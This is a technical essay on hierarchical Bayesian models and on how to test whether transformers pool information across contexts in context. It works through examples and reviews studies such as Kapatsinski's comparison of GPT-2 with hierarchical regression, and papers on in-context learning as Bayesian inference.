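In an example with 13 contexts, two observations per context and σ² = 4, the context averages have a mean of 10 and squared deviations that sum to 30. The James–Stein calculation then gives τ² = 1. For a context with an average of 14, the plug-in estimate is 11.33 with a variance of 0.67, as before. The approximation from Bakshy and Sekhon adds 0.10 to the variance for uncertainty in μ and 1.42 for uncertainty in τ², for a total of 2.19, but it ignores the constraint that τ² cannot be negative. The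 full integral, with a flat prior on τ², gives an estimate of 11.67 and a variance of 1.61. The plug-in variance is less than half of that, but the plug-in predictions are only modestly worse because both methods add observation noise of variance 4. For this context, the plug-in method loses about 0.03 bits per prediction.

The shortcut fails more badly when there are few contexts. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the context averages minus the part that noise explains, set to zero if the result is negative. Suppose the true τ² is 1, with σ² = 4 and two observations per context as before. The estimate is then zero about 49% of the time with three contexts, and about 9% of the time with thirty. An estimate of zero means complete pooling, which ignores the possibility that the contexts differ. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of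 Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, report the same weakness for maximum-likelihood estimates of how regression coefficients vary between groups, and add a weak prior to prevent it. A prompt may well contain only a few contexts, so the reference predictor for a test of in-context pooling should average over τ².

### Regression, and why ridge is a special case

Many experiments on in-context learning use regression, in which a prompt lists inputs with their outcomes and the model has to predict the outcome for a new input. In a hierarchical version, each context has its own vector of coefficients β<sub>j</sub>, and these vectors come from a common normal distribution with mean *b* and covariance matrix Σ. If X<sub>j</sub> holds the inputs of context *j* and y<sub>j</sub> the outcomes, the posterior of β<sub>j</sub> is normal with covariance and mean

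$$V_j=\left(\frac{X_j^{\top}X_j}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1},\qquad \hat\beta_j=V_j\left(\frac{X_j^{\top}y_j}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma^{-1}b\right)$$

Koenker and Gu credit this result to Lindley and Smith, whose 1972 paper started the modern development of hierarchical models. The result has the same structure as before, with matrices in place of single numbers. The prediction at a new input *x* has mean x<sup>⊤</sup>β̂<sub>j</sub> and variance σ² + x<sup>⊤</sup>V<sub>j</sub>x.

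Now set *b* to zero and let the coefficients vary independently, each with variance τ². The posterior mean becomes

$$\hat\beta_j=\left(X_j^{\top}X_j+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}X_j^{\top}y_j$$

This is ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where λ = σ²/τ². It shrinks the coefficients towards zero and uses no data from other contexts.

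An example with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose a context has inputs 1 and 2 with outcomes 3 and 6, which a slope of 3 fits perfectly, and let σ² = 4 and τ² = 1. Ridge regression gives a slope of 15/9, or 1.67. If slopes in this group average 2, the hierarchical estimate is (15 + 4 × 2)/9, or 2.56. At input 3, ridge regression predicts 5.0 and the hierarchical model predicts 7.7, both with a variance of 8.

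If the training tasks have coefficients centred on zero with a known spread, ridge regression is the correct reference. To test pooling, the tester has to vary *b* from prompt to prompt, as in the example with the bags of coins. With the inputs above, the fitted slope of each context has variance τ² + σ²/5 = 1.8 around *b*, and after *J* such contexts the remaining variance of *b* is 1.8/*J*.

Tuning λ on the data uses the data to choose the prior, which Koenker and Gu count as empirical Bayes. A tester should decide whether to allow this in the reference.

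### Two-valued tokens

For contexts followed by A or B, the natural counterpart of the normal group is a Beta distribution. It is convenient to write it as Beta(mκ, (1 − m)κ), where *m* is the mean probability of A across the group and κ is the strength of pooling. After *k* As in *n* observations, the prediction is

$$P(\text{A next})=\frac{k+m\kappa}{n+\kappa}=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{k}{n}+\frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot m$$

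The prior has the same effect as κ earlier observations, a fraction *m* of which were As. The flat prior is the case *m* = 0.5 and κ = 2, which gives the familiar 6/34 for the coin. In the normal model, the ratio σ²/τ² plays the same part as κ. With *m* = 0.2, a code name seen twice and one seen 200 times would have these predictions:

| κ | Standard deviation between contexts | After 2 As in 2 | After 60 As in 200 |
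|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

MacKay and Peto's *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model* (1995) applies this formula to a whole vocabulary, with the preceding word as the context. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and *m* becomes a list with one entry per word. In its preliminary experiments, the most probable strength of pooling ranged from about 1.4 to 60.

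They also explain why the shared mean should not be each word's overall frequency. In their example, a speaker keeps inserting the phrase "you see". The words "you" and "see" are equally frequent, but "you" follows many different words, while "see" follows only "you". After a word the listener has never heard before, "you" should therefore be more likely than "see". The hierarchical model predicts this because its shared mean depends mainly on how many contexts a word has appeared in, whereas pooled frequencies would make the two words equally likely. For the same reason, the context with 200 observations did not dominate μ.

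MacKay and Peto trained their hierarchical model on about two million words from the Canadian parliament and compared it with deleted interpolation, then the usual way to mix predictions from longer and shorter contexts. On a test sample of 243,000 tokens, the hierarchical model's perplexity (2 to the power of the average log loss in bits) was 89.1, and deleted interpolation's was between 88.5 and 89.6, depending on its settings. The two were practically equal in accuracy, although MacKay and Peto computed the hierarchical model's mixing weights from a formula and had to tune those of deleted interpolation on held-out text.

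The strength of pooling also has to be inferred. Suppose *m* is known to be 0.2, and κ is either 2 or 50 with equal prior probability. A rare code name has appeared twice, followed by A both times. Five other code names have each appeared ten times. In one data set, A followed each of these five twice. In another, A never followed three of them and followed the other two five times each. In both data sets, A followed 10 of the 50 appearances of these five names.

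For each κ, the probability of a context's observed sequence is a ratio of Beta functions,

$$P(y_j\mid m,\kappa)=\frac{B\big(k_j+m\kappa,\;n_j-k_j+(1-m)\kappa\big)}{B\big(m\kappa,\;(1-m)\kappa\big)}$$

and multiplying over all six code names gives the likelihood of κ. In the first data set, the odds are about 57 to 1 in favour of κ = 50, and the prediction for the rare code name is 0.24. In the second, they are about 148 to 1 in favour of κ = 2, and the prediction is 0.60. The evidence that moves it is the spread among the other code names.

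To save computation, MacKay and Peto plugged in the most probable hyperparameters. They expected the posterior to be so sharply peaked that averaging would change little, which is reasonable with thousands of contexts but may not be in a short prompt. If the prompt has only one other code name, seen ten times with two As, the odds for κ = 50 are just 1.2 to 1. The full Bayesian prediction for the rare code name is then 0.40, whereas plugging in κ = 50 gives 0.23, which is 0.10 bits worse.

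### Where the closed forms end

The normal and Beta models both have exact formulas when their hyperparameters are known, and the normal model still does when only μ is unknown. If τ² is also unknown, the calculation requires a one-dimensional numerical integral. If the Beta model's *m* and κ are unknown, it requires a two-dimensional integral, which is still quick to compute on a grid. The lecture notes *Hierarchical Models* give *m* and κ separate priors.

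A logistic model puts the normal distribution on the log odds of A instead of on its probability. This makes it easy to add predictors, such as the type of word that came before, and Stan's *Hierarchical Logistic Regression* describes such a model with a vector of coefficients for each context. But a normal prior multiplied by a likelihood for two-valued data does not give a standard distribution, so there is no closed-form solution even for a single context with known hyperparameters. Numerical integration still works with one log-odds parameter per context, but several coefficients and unknown hyperparameters create too many dimensions for a grid, so researchers use approximations or simulation. Kapatsinski fitted a logistic model of this kind alongside GPT-2.

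The standard simulation method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long series of parameter values, or draws, that appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The reference prediction is the average of the predicted probabilities over these draws. The averaging must come before the logarithm because log loss applies to the final prediction. If the posterior standard deviation of a probability near 0.2 is 0.1, then 4,000 independent draws give an error of about 0.0016, which adds roughly 0.00001 bits to the loss. A hundred draws would add about 0.0005 bits, which could matter when the gap to Bayes is a few thousandths of a bit.

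Simulation can be slow, especially when the spread is small and the contexts' parameters become tightly linked to it. The blog post *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models* (2026) discusses fixing the spread to save time. It also recommends finding starting values with Pathfinder, a fast approximate algorithm, and then estimating all the parameters together. The second option is better for a reference predictor because fixing the spread would bring back the errors of the plug-in method.

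### Rival predictions to compute

A close match with the hierarchical prediction means little if a simpler rule gives nearly the same number. For the rare code name and the two data sets above, the main rivals predict:

| Predictor | Rule | Other code names alike | Other code names different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, full Bayes | Average over both values of κ | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Plug-in | Use only the more probable κ | 0.23 | 0.60 |
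| No pooling | Own data with a flat prior | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Complete pooling | Share of As in all the data | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Copying | Give 99% to whatever followed last time | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The copying rule belongs on the list because repeating earlier text is a simple way to do well on many prompts. The tester has to assign its predictions a probability slightly below 1, since a single wrong prediction would otherwise make the rule's log loss infinite.

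On the first data set, complete pooling is indistinguishable from the hierarchical model. On the second, under the hierarchical prediction, complete pooling loses 0.44 bits on average and no pooling loses only 0.08. A transformer that used complete pooling would pass on the first data set and fail on the second, so a tester needs both. Neither data set can separate full Bayes from the plug-in method. The prompt with a single other code name is much better for this, because the two methods predict 0.40 and 0.23.

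The reference can also be wrong because the group's distribution has a different shape from the one assumed. Bakshy and Sekhon caution that a normal distribution does poorly when most effects are close to zero and a few are large. For a pretrained model, it is therefore worth computing both versions of partial pooling in the Stan case study, one with a Beta distribution of probabilities and one with a normal distribution of log odds.

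### Checking the reference

Mistakes in a reference predictor are easy to make and look like failures of the transformer. *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* makes one in its shortcut formula for a school's effect. The formula estimates μ from all the schools, then uses the result as a prior and combines it with the school's own data, so it counts those data twice. In the example with three contexts, σ² = 4, τ² = 1 and two observations each, the shortcut gives a posterior variance of 1.00 instead of the correct 1.11. The estimates for the eight schools come from step-by-step sampling later in the same notes, which does not use the shortcut.

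Computing the answer a second way can catch this error. The two other contexts leave μ with a variance of 1.5, so the prior for this context has variance 2.5, and the context's own data add a precision of 1/2. The posterior variance is therefore 1/(1/2.5 + 1/2), or 1.11. A more general check is to feed the same observations to the reference in several orders. The product of its successive predictions must be the same each time.

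Simulation-based calibration is a standard test for simulation software. The tester draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, computes the posterior, and repeats this many times. A 90% posterior interval should contain the true parameter in 90% of the runs. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, since a program that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass. Comparing how strongly two programs pull the estimates for different contexts together can expose this failure.

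### Neural networks that approximate the posterior

Computation time is an obstacle because the posterior changes with every observation in a prompt. A test with 1,000 prompts and 200 predictions in each needs 200,000 posteriors. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. Researchers simulate many data sets from the statistical model and train a neural network to map data to posteriors. They can then apply the trained network to new data almost instantly.

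Hierarchical models are awkward for this method because the number of parameters depends on the number of contexts. Habermann, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models*, solved the problem for two-level models by splitting the posterior. One network infers the hyperparameters from all the data. A second, reused for every context, infers that context's parameters from its data and the hyperparameters. In one application, they trained the networks on 100,000 simulated air traffic data sets, each covering 10 to 30 countries and 5 to 30 years. They checked calibration and compared the strength of pooling with Stan's on 100 simulated data sets, reasoning that a subtle error would probably show up first in the pooling. The networks' pooling closely matched Stan's.

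In September 2026, Habermann, Radev and colleagues, in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, replaced the hand-made split with an algorithm that derives it from a diagram of the model. The algorithm also handles crossed designs, in which each observation belongs to two kinds of context at once. The researchers compared the results with Stan on three data sets:

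| Data | Training time | Time for 4,000 draws | Stan's time for an equivalent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | About 1 minute | 0.04 seconds | About the same |
| Skin images outlined by several experts | About 1.5 hours | 2 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Bird counts, over 6,500 parameters | About 12 hours | 4 seconds | 35 minutes |

For the skin images, the network saves enough time to make up for its training after about seven analyses. With a model that slow, computing the 200,000 posteriors would take Stan about five years on one machine and the trained network under five days. Training a network has no advantage for a small model like the eight schools, and for two-valued tokens with a common *m* and κ, a grid is simpler than either Stan or a network.

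The estimates agreed well with Stan's, except that in the bird model the network slightly underestimated the spread between regions and the spread between survey squares. The error is small, but it matters because a spread that is too low produces too much pooling. Habermann and colleagues also note that such networks usually work only for numbers of contexts within the range they were trained on, and may become inaccurate when real data do not fit the simulated model. A tester who uses one as a reference should train it on data sets as small as the first few lines of a prompt, and compare it with a grid or with Stan on a sample of the actual prompts. Without that comparison, a gap between the transformer and the reference could come from an error in either network.

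## GPT-2 compared with hierarchical regression on an artificial language

In a study first posted in February 2026, Kapatsinski fine-tuned GPT-2 on a tiny artificial language and fitted a hierarchical regression to the same strings. (Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new text.) A known formula generated the language, so Kapatsinski could compare both models' predictions with the true probabilities. GPT-2's pooling happens in its weights, because the prompts used for prediction named a context but contained no observations from it.

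### The language and the two learners

Every string has three tokens. The last is A or B, the middle one is X or Y, and the first is one of 110 tokens that Kapatsinski added to GPT-2's vocabulary. Ten of the new tokens appear only before one of the two middle tokens, and the other hundred only before the other. Each new token is therefore a context, like the code names earlier, and X and Y mark two groups. The probability of A in context *j* comes from

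$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\pm b+u_j,\qquad u_j\sim N(0,s^2)$$

where the sign depends on whether the middle token is X or Y. X raised the probability of A in half the runs and Y in the other half. In the main simulations *b* was 1, which gives a typical context a probability of 0.73 in one group and 0.27 in the other. The spread *s* varied between 1 and 2. In the first group, contexts one standard deviation either side of the middle have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88 if *s* is 1, and 0.27 and 0.95 if *s* is 2.

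Each dataset had 1,000 strings, and the frequencies of the contexts followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on. If the strings divide equally between X and Y, the most common of the hundred contexts occurs about 96 times, the tenth about 10 times and the last about once. In the group of ten contexts, the counts range from about 171 to 17. A context that occurs once has an observed share of As of either 0 or 1, whatever its true probability.

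Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets for each setting, trained GPT-2 on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), and recorded the probabilities it assigned to A and B after every epoch. The language is small enough for GPT-2 to memorize, so limited capacity would not force it to pool. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 was not biased toward treating the new tokens differently from one another.

The regression was a Bayesian hierarchical logistic model with an effect for X versus Y and a shift in log odds for each context. The priors were wide. The intercept and the effect of X versus Y had normal priors with a standard deviation of 5, and the spread of the shifts had a half-normal prior with a scale of 3.

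### Measuring how much each model pools

To measure pooling, Kapatsinski ran a second regression on the models' predictions. It predicts the probability of A that a model gives in a context from the share of As observed in that context, the share in the whole group, and the interaction of each with the context's frequency. If a learner does no pooling, the group's share should have no effect once the context's own share is included, and if it pools completely, only the group's share should matter. With adaptive pooling, both should matter, but the group's share should matter less and the context's own share more as the context becomes more frequent.

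Kapatsinski used beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1 whose coefficients normally describe changes in log odds. A linear regression on log odds led to the same results. The results for GPT-2 after epoch 11 and for the hierarchical regression were:

| Predictor | GPT-2, epoch 11 | Hierarchical regression |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.22 | −2.11 |
| Group's share of As | 2.88 | 2.68 |
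| Context's own share of As | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Group's share × frequency | −0.060 | −0.035 |
| Own share × frequency | 0.067 | 0.036 |

Suppose a context has occurred once, followed by A, in a group where A follows 30% of the time. If frequency is entered as a plain count, these coefficients imply that the probability of A coming next is about 0.53 for GPT-2 and 0.51 for the regression, so both models discount the single observation heavily.

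Kapatsinski describes the two columns as qualitatively very similar. The main effects differ by less than 10%, but GPT-2's interactions with frequency are 1.7 and 1.9 times as large as the regression's, so at this epoch GPT-2 separates rare contexts from common ones more sharply. The coefficients are only a linear summary. If frequency is again read as a plain count, they imply that GPT-2's reliance on the group would reach zero at 48 occurrences and then turn negative, which makes no sense for a pooling weight.

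The choice of epoch 11 accounts for some of the resemblance between GPT-2 and the hierarchical regression. GPT-2's predictions correlated best with the true probabilities at that epoch, and two accurate estimates of the same probabilities will be similar even if the learners reached them in different ways.

Pooling also depended on how much the contexts in a group differed. Here Kapatsinski used GPT-2 at epoch 18, when it fit best across the values of *s*. Greater variance between contexts weakened the effect of the group's share by similar amounts in the two models (interactions of −0.53 for GPT-2 and −0.59 for the regression) and strengthened the effect of the context's own share (0.54 and 0.57).

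In both models, a group of a hundred contexts influenced the predictions for its members more than a group of ten did, as expected when the group mean has to be estimated. This effect was weaker in GPT-2. In the regression, a larger group also made a context's frequency matter more. GPT-2 did not show this second effect at the start of training, but later showed it about as strongly as the regression did.

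### From complete pooling to very little

After one epoch, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all contexts with the same middle token alike, which is complete pooling within each group. By epoch 20 it distinguished between contexts in the same group, and by epoch 25 it relied mostly on each context's own data. The group's influence kept falling but was still above zero at epoch 50.

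The effect of frequency grew until about epoch 11, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant by epoch 40. GPT-2 still pooled a little at that point, but about equally for rare and common contexts, so its pooling was no longer adaptive. Its fit to the true probabilities also peaked at epoch 11. Kapatsinski calls this the "sweet spot", the point in training where pooling is most adaptive and predictions are most accurate.

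Even at its best epoch, GPT-2 usually recovered the true probabilities less accurately than the regression. The regression had a large advantage because it assumes the formula that generated the data and only has to estimate the numbers in it. GPT-2 came closer when the two groups differed more. In preliminary simulations with *b* = 3, where a typical context has a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, Kapatsinski reports accuracies of about 93% for GPT-2 and 96% for the regression. Training beyond about ten epochs still made GPT-2's fit worse.

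This case may be closer to real language, where context nearly fixes many choices. For example, most English adjectives strongly favour either *-ness* or *-ity* as the ending of their noun. If one occurrence reliably shows which outcome always follows in a context, it is sensible to rely on that occurrence even when the context is rare, and pooling heavily across contexts would be a mistake.

Models trained on ordinary text also seem to learn groups before individuals. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a network trained on biographies first learns the overall distribution of each attribute and only later which value belongs to which person. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared GPT-2's predictions after verbs such as "give" and "sell" with those after verbs such as "go" and "walk" at 450 checkpoints during pretraining. The two classes became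 distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. For two other verb classes, both changes began at the same time.

However, whether a model learns differences between classes or between individual verbs first is weak evidence of whether it pools information across verbs. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) simulated learners that estimate each verb's distribution only from that verb's occurrences, after adding a fixed count *k* to every word in a 1,000-word vocabulary. Differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs when *k* was 0.1 or below, but differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs when *k* was 1, even though the learners shared no information between verbs.

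Such a learner would fail the pooling test on the artificial language, because its prediction for a context does not depend on the rest of the group once the context's own share and frequency are fixed. The coefficients for the group's share are therefore much better evidence than the order of learning that GPT-2 used data from other contexts.

### Stopping early as a form of shrinkage

A network can pool in this way without estimating how much contexts differ. Take normally distributed observations instead of As and Bs, hold the group mean μ fixed, and fit each context's deviation from μ by gradient descent in very small steps, starting from zero. Each observation pulls on its context's deviation, so the deviation of a common context changes faster. After training time *t*, the estimate is

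$$\hat\theta_j(t)=\mu+\left(1-e^{-n_jt}\right)(\bar y_j-\mu)$$

The weight on the context's own data is 1 − e<sup>−n<sub>j</sub>t</sup>. Like the Bayesian weight, it rises from 0 towards 1 as *n<sub>j</sub>* grows, with training time in the place of τ²/σ². It behaves as follows for a rare and a common context:

| Training time *t* | Weight after 2 observations | Weight after 20 observations | Difference |
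|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The gap between the two contexts widens and then closes, as the effect of frequency did in GPT-2. Statisticians have studied this kind of shrinkage for decades. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that gradient descent in infinitely small steps, stopped at time *t*, has at most 1.69 times the estimation risk of ridge regression with penalty 1/*t*.

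The effect of diversity is harder to explain this way, because the weight in the formula does not depend on how much contexts differ. That makes it the most interesting of Kapatsinski's results for the hierarchical hypothesis, but it is not decisive. A network with hidden layers may learn large differences sooner than small ones, as Kapatsinski's account of gradual separation suggests. A group with varied contexts would then show less pooling at any given epoch, even if the network never estimated how much those contexts differ.

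GPT-2's pooling keeps changing as training continues, whereas the data and the prior determine the hierarchical regression's posterior, and running the software for longer only computes it more precisely. Kapatsinski used the true probabilities to find the best epoch for GPT-2. These are unavailable for real text, but a developer could instead stop training when the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

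### More epochs and more data

Kapatsinski suggests that a larger corpus would act like more epochs, which would mean that today's large models pool little even if they are trained on most of their text only once. Both expose the model to each context more often, but new text provides new evidence, while another epoch repeats the same sample, including its accidents. Kapatsinski also notes that repeated passes raise a model's confidence without giving it independent evidence.

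The rare code name from the earlier examples has a prior mean of 0.2 and a pooling strength of 10. A followed both of its occurrences, so the correct prediction is 0.33. After ten epochs, the learner has seen 20 As in 20 presentations. If it counted these as separate observations, it would predict 22/30, or 0.73. If the name instead occurred 18 more times in new text, and its true probability of A were 0.2, the learner would expect to see three or four more As and would predict about 0.25. The name's own data get a weight of two thirds in both cases, but that weight is justified only when the additional occurrences come from new text.

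Pretraining experiments show the same difference in overall loss, though they do not measure pooling. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated and on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

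Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* that held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Kapatsinski's 11 epochs are within that range, but the best number of epochs depends on the model and the data. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with a fixed corpus, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

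Extra epochs can therefore substitute for a larger corpus only if there are few of them. Large models may also be trained on parts of their data several times. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives an example in which the best 5% of the text is repeated seven times and the worst 40% is discarded. A larger corpus adds new rare contexts as well as more occurrences of the old ones, so pooling remains useful.

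### What a behavioural comparison leaves open

Kapatsinski compares only predictions, on the view that whether a learner pools matters more than how it pools. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 will treat a rare word. Using only predictions also allows a direct comparison between two systems that have nothing in common internally.

The comparison leaves open whether GPT-2 represents groups at all. In this language, every context in a group is followed by the same middle token, so the network can learn one adjustment for that token and a separate one for each new token, then add them together without learning which contexts belong together. Houghton and Kapatsinski caution that the pooling in GPT-2 is not evidence of abstract categories, since it can arise because similar contexts have overlapping representations.

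A network's internal representations can contain structure that its predictions do not require. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class contributed separately to the next token. They split the networks' internal representations into a part for the word, a part for the class and a part specific to the combination of the two. Even when the language contained nothing specific to the combinations, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer had a small but detectable combination-specific part in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

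Agreement on this language also may not carry over to natural text, where no shared token marks the relevant similarities. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, studied how language models order pairs such as "bread and butter". According to Kapatsinski, the models matched the preferences for specific pairs but showed no significant sensitivity to general factors that affect order across pairs. Kapatsinski replies that the models may not represent some of those factors, such as word length or the social status of the people named, and a model cannot pool over a similarity it does not represent.

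The experiment also does not show what GPT-2 would do with a new group in its prompt, because GPT-2 learned about the 110 contexts only through weight updates.

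## Transformers trained on tasks drawn from a known prior

To test learning from the prompt instead, an experimenter has to put a new task in every prompt, as in the heap of coins example. The experimenter decides how often each kind of task occurs and therefore knows the prior. Contexts that share hyperparameters require separate experiments.

### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Training on log loss can lead these transformers to follow Bayes' rule, even though it isn't built into them. If the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, then among training sequences that begin with the same 32 flips, 5 of them heads, 6/34 have heads as the next flip. The network has to give one probability for all of these sequences, and its average loss is lowest if it gives 6/34, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads.

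For the general case, write *h* for the observations so far, *y* for the next one, *p*(*y*|*h*) for the posterior predictive and *q*(*y*|*h*) for the network's prediction. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*y*|*h*) splits the expected loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

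The term without *q* is the loss of the posterior predictive, which training cannot reduce. The KL term is the gap to Bayes. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the network's predictions equal the posterior predictive after every history that can occur.

The identity specifies where the minimum is but does not guarantee that training reaches it. According to Aswadi and colleagues, the ideal conditions are unlimited data, sufficient capacity and perfect optimization. Their experiments use new sequences at every training step, so memorizing particular sequences does not help the network. The tasks that generate the sequences must also be new, because with a fixed list of tasks the identity still holds but *p* is the posterior predictive for that list. Capacity depends on architecture as well as size. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, small transformers came very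 close to exact posteriors, whereas the matched networks without attention did not.

The identity puts no constraint on prompts that never occur in training, and almost none on very rare ones.

Many of the regression experiments train on squared error instead of log loss. The best prediction is then the posterior mean, so a perfect match shows that the network has the right centre for the posterior, but not whether it has the right spread.

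### Two early versions of the idea

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model infers a document's hidden concept. They modelled each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

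A prompt made of examples is unlikely under such a distribution. A biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a prompt might go from a name to a nationality and then to another name. Xie and colleagues proved that a Bayesian predictor can still find the right concept if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples can obscure. The odds of every wrong concept then shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows.

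The proof applies to an ideal model that fits its training distribution exactly. The experiments tested real transformers, trained on 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens in all) generated from a mixture of five concepts. Their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept. It also failed when the prompt came from a concept outside the five, as expected of a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those five.

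Other results show that a low training loss guarantees little about how a network handles prompts of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same held-out loss, 1.33, but accuracies of 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older type of sequence network, had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Strings of unconnected examples are improbable under the training distribution, so a network's performance on them barely affects its loss.

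Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used the log-loss identity to train prior-data fitted networks, a form of amortized inference. These networks learn from data sets simulated from a prior and predict held-out outcomes directly, without first computing a posterior over the task. They don't receive the positional information that transformers normally do, so the order of the examples cannot affect their predictions.

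They tested the method on Gaussian processes, a class of priors over functions whose exact posterior predictive can be computed. The network's averages and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones on data sets with up to 2,000 examples. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown, no exact answer was available. The network had a lower log loss than either the plug-in method or Markov chain Monte Carlo, and it was more than 200 times faster than the plug-in method. By the identity, a lower loss still means a smaller gap from the exact posterior predictive.

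### Errors that training can and cannot remove

In a theory first posted in October 2025, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, used the counterpart of the identity for squared error. Let *f* be the true value of the function at a new input, *B* the posterior mean and *M* the network's prediction. The error *M* − *f* is the sum of *M* − *B* and *B* − *f*. Given the prompt, *B* − *f* averages zero, so the cross term disappears when one squares the sum:

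$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(M-B)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid\text{prompt})\big]$$

Pretraining can shrink the gap to Bayes, *M* − *B*. Only more examples in the prompt can shrink the posterior variance.

The theory bounds each part. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, with *m* internal features and *N* training prompts of *p* examples each, the expected gap is at most of the order of

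$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the dimension of one input–outcome pair and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the prompt. More features reduce the first term but require more data. For a mixture of several families of tasks, Wakayama and Suzuki also prove, under conditions that make the families distinguishable, that uncertainty about the family disappears exponentially fast as the prompt grows.

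The guarantee implied by "Provably" in the title is therefore limited. The bound on the gap applies to equal attention, not to the attention in ordinary transformers, and it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training prompts. Only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds those weights.

Their main experiment used a 12-layer GPT-2-style network. In half of the prompts, the outcome was a linear function of five inputs, and in the other half, each input first passed through the S-shaped function tanh. The coefficients were centred on 3 for the linear family and −3 for the tanh family. After the network was trained on 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples each, the mean squared difference between its predictions and the Bayesian predictions was below 0.01. With three or four examples in the prompt, the network was about as accurate as a Bayesian predictor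 given the correct family in advance.

A harder version added a third family. At the lowest noise level, the mean squared errors were:

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Bayes, family unknown | Bayes, family known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

The transformer follows the predictor that has to infer the family, including its large errors at the start. After five examples, the transformer's error is still 43% above that predictor's, but the absolute difference is only 0.047, which can be hard to see on a plot.

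### Recognizing a task while solving it

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, had earlier run a similar test with ten inputs and no noise. The first coefficient was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. The posterior mean for such a mixture is

$$\hat y=\beta_1\hat y_1+\beta_2\hat y_2,\qquad \beta_i\propto\alpha_i\,p_i(\text{prompt})$$

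where ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction under family *i*, α<sub>i</sub> is the family's prior probability and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability density that it gives the prompt. Suppose the only example has all ten inputs equal to 1 and an outcome of 3. The odds are then 7.4 to 1 in favour of a first coefficient of 3, so the Bayesian estimate of that coefficient is 2.28. A learner that first chose a family and then solved the task would use 3.

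The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian mixture at every prompt length. Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts, so Panwar and colleagues also compared coefficients. They collected the transformer's predictions at 20 new inputs after the same prompt and solved for the coefficients that would produce them. These coefficients were also nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. This suggests that the network recognizes the task and solves it at the same time, as the formula does, rather than in two separate steps.

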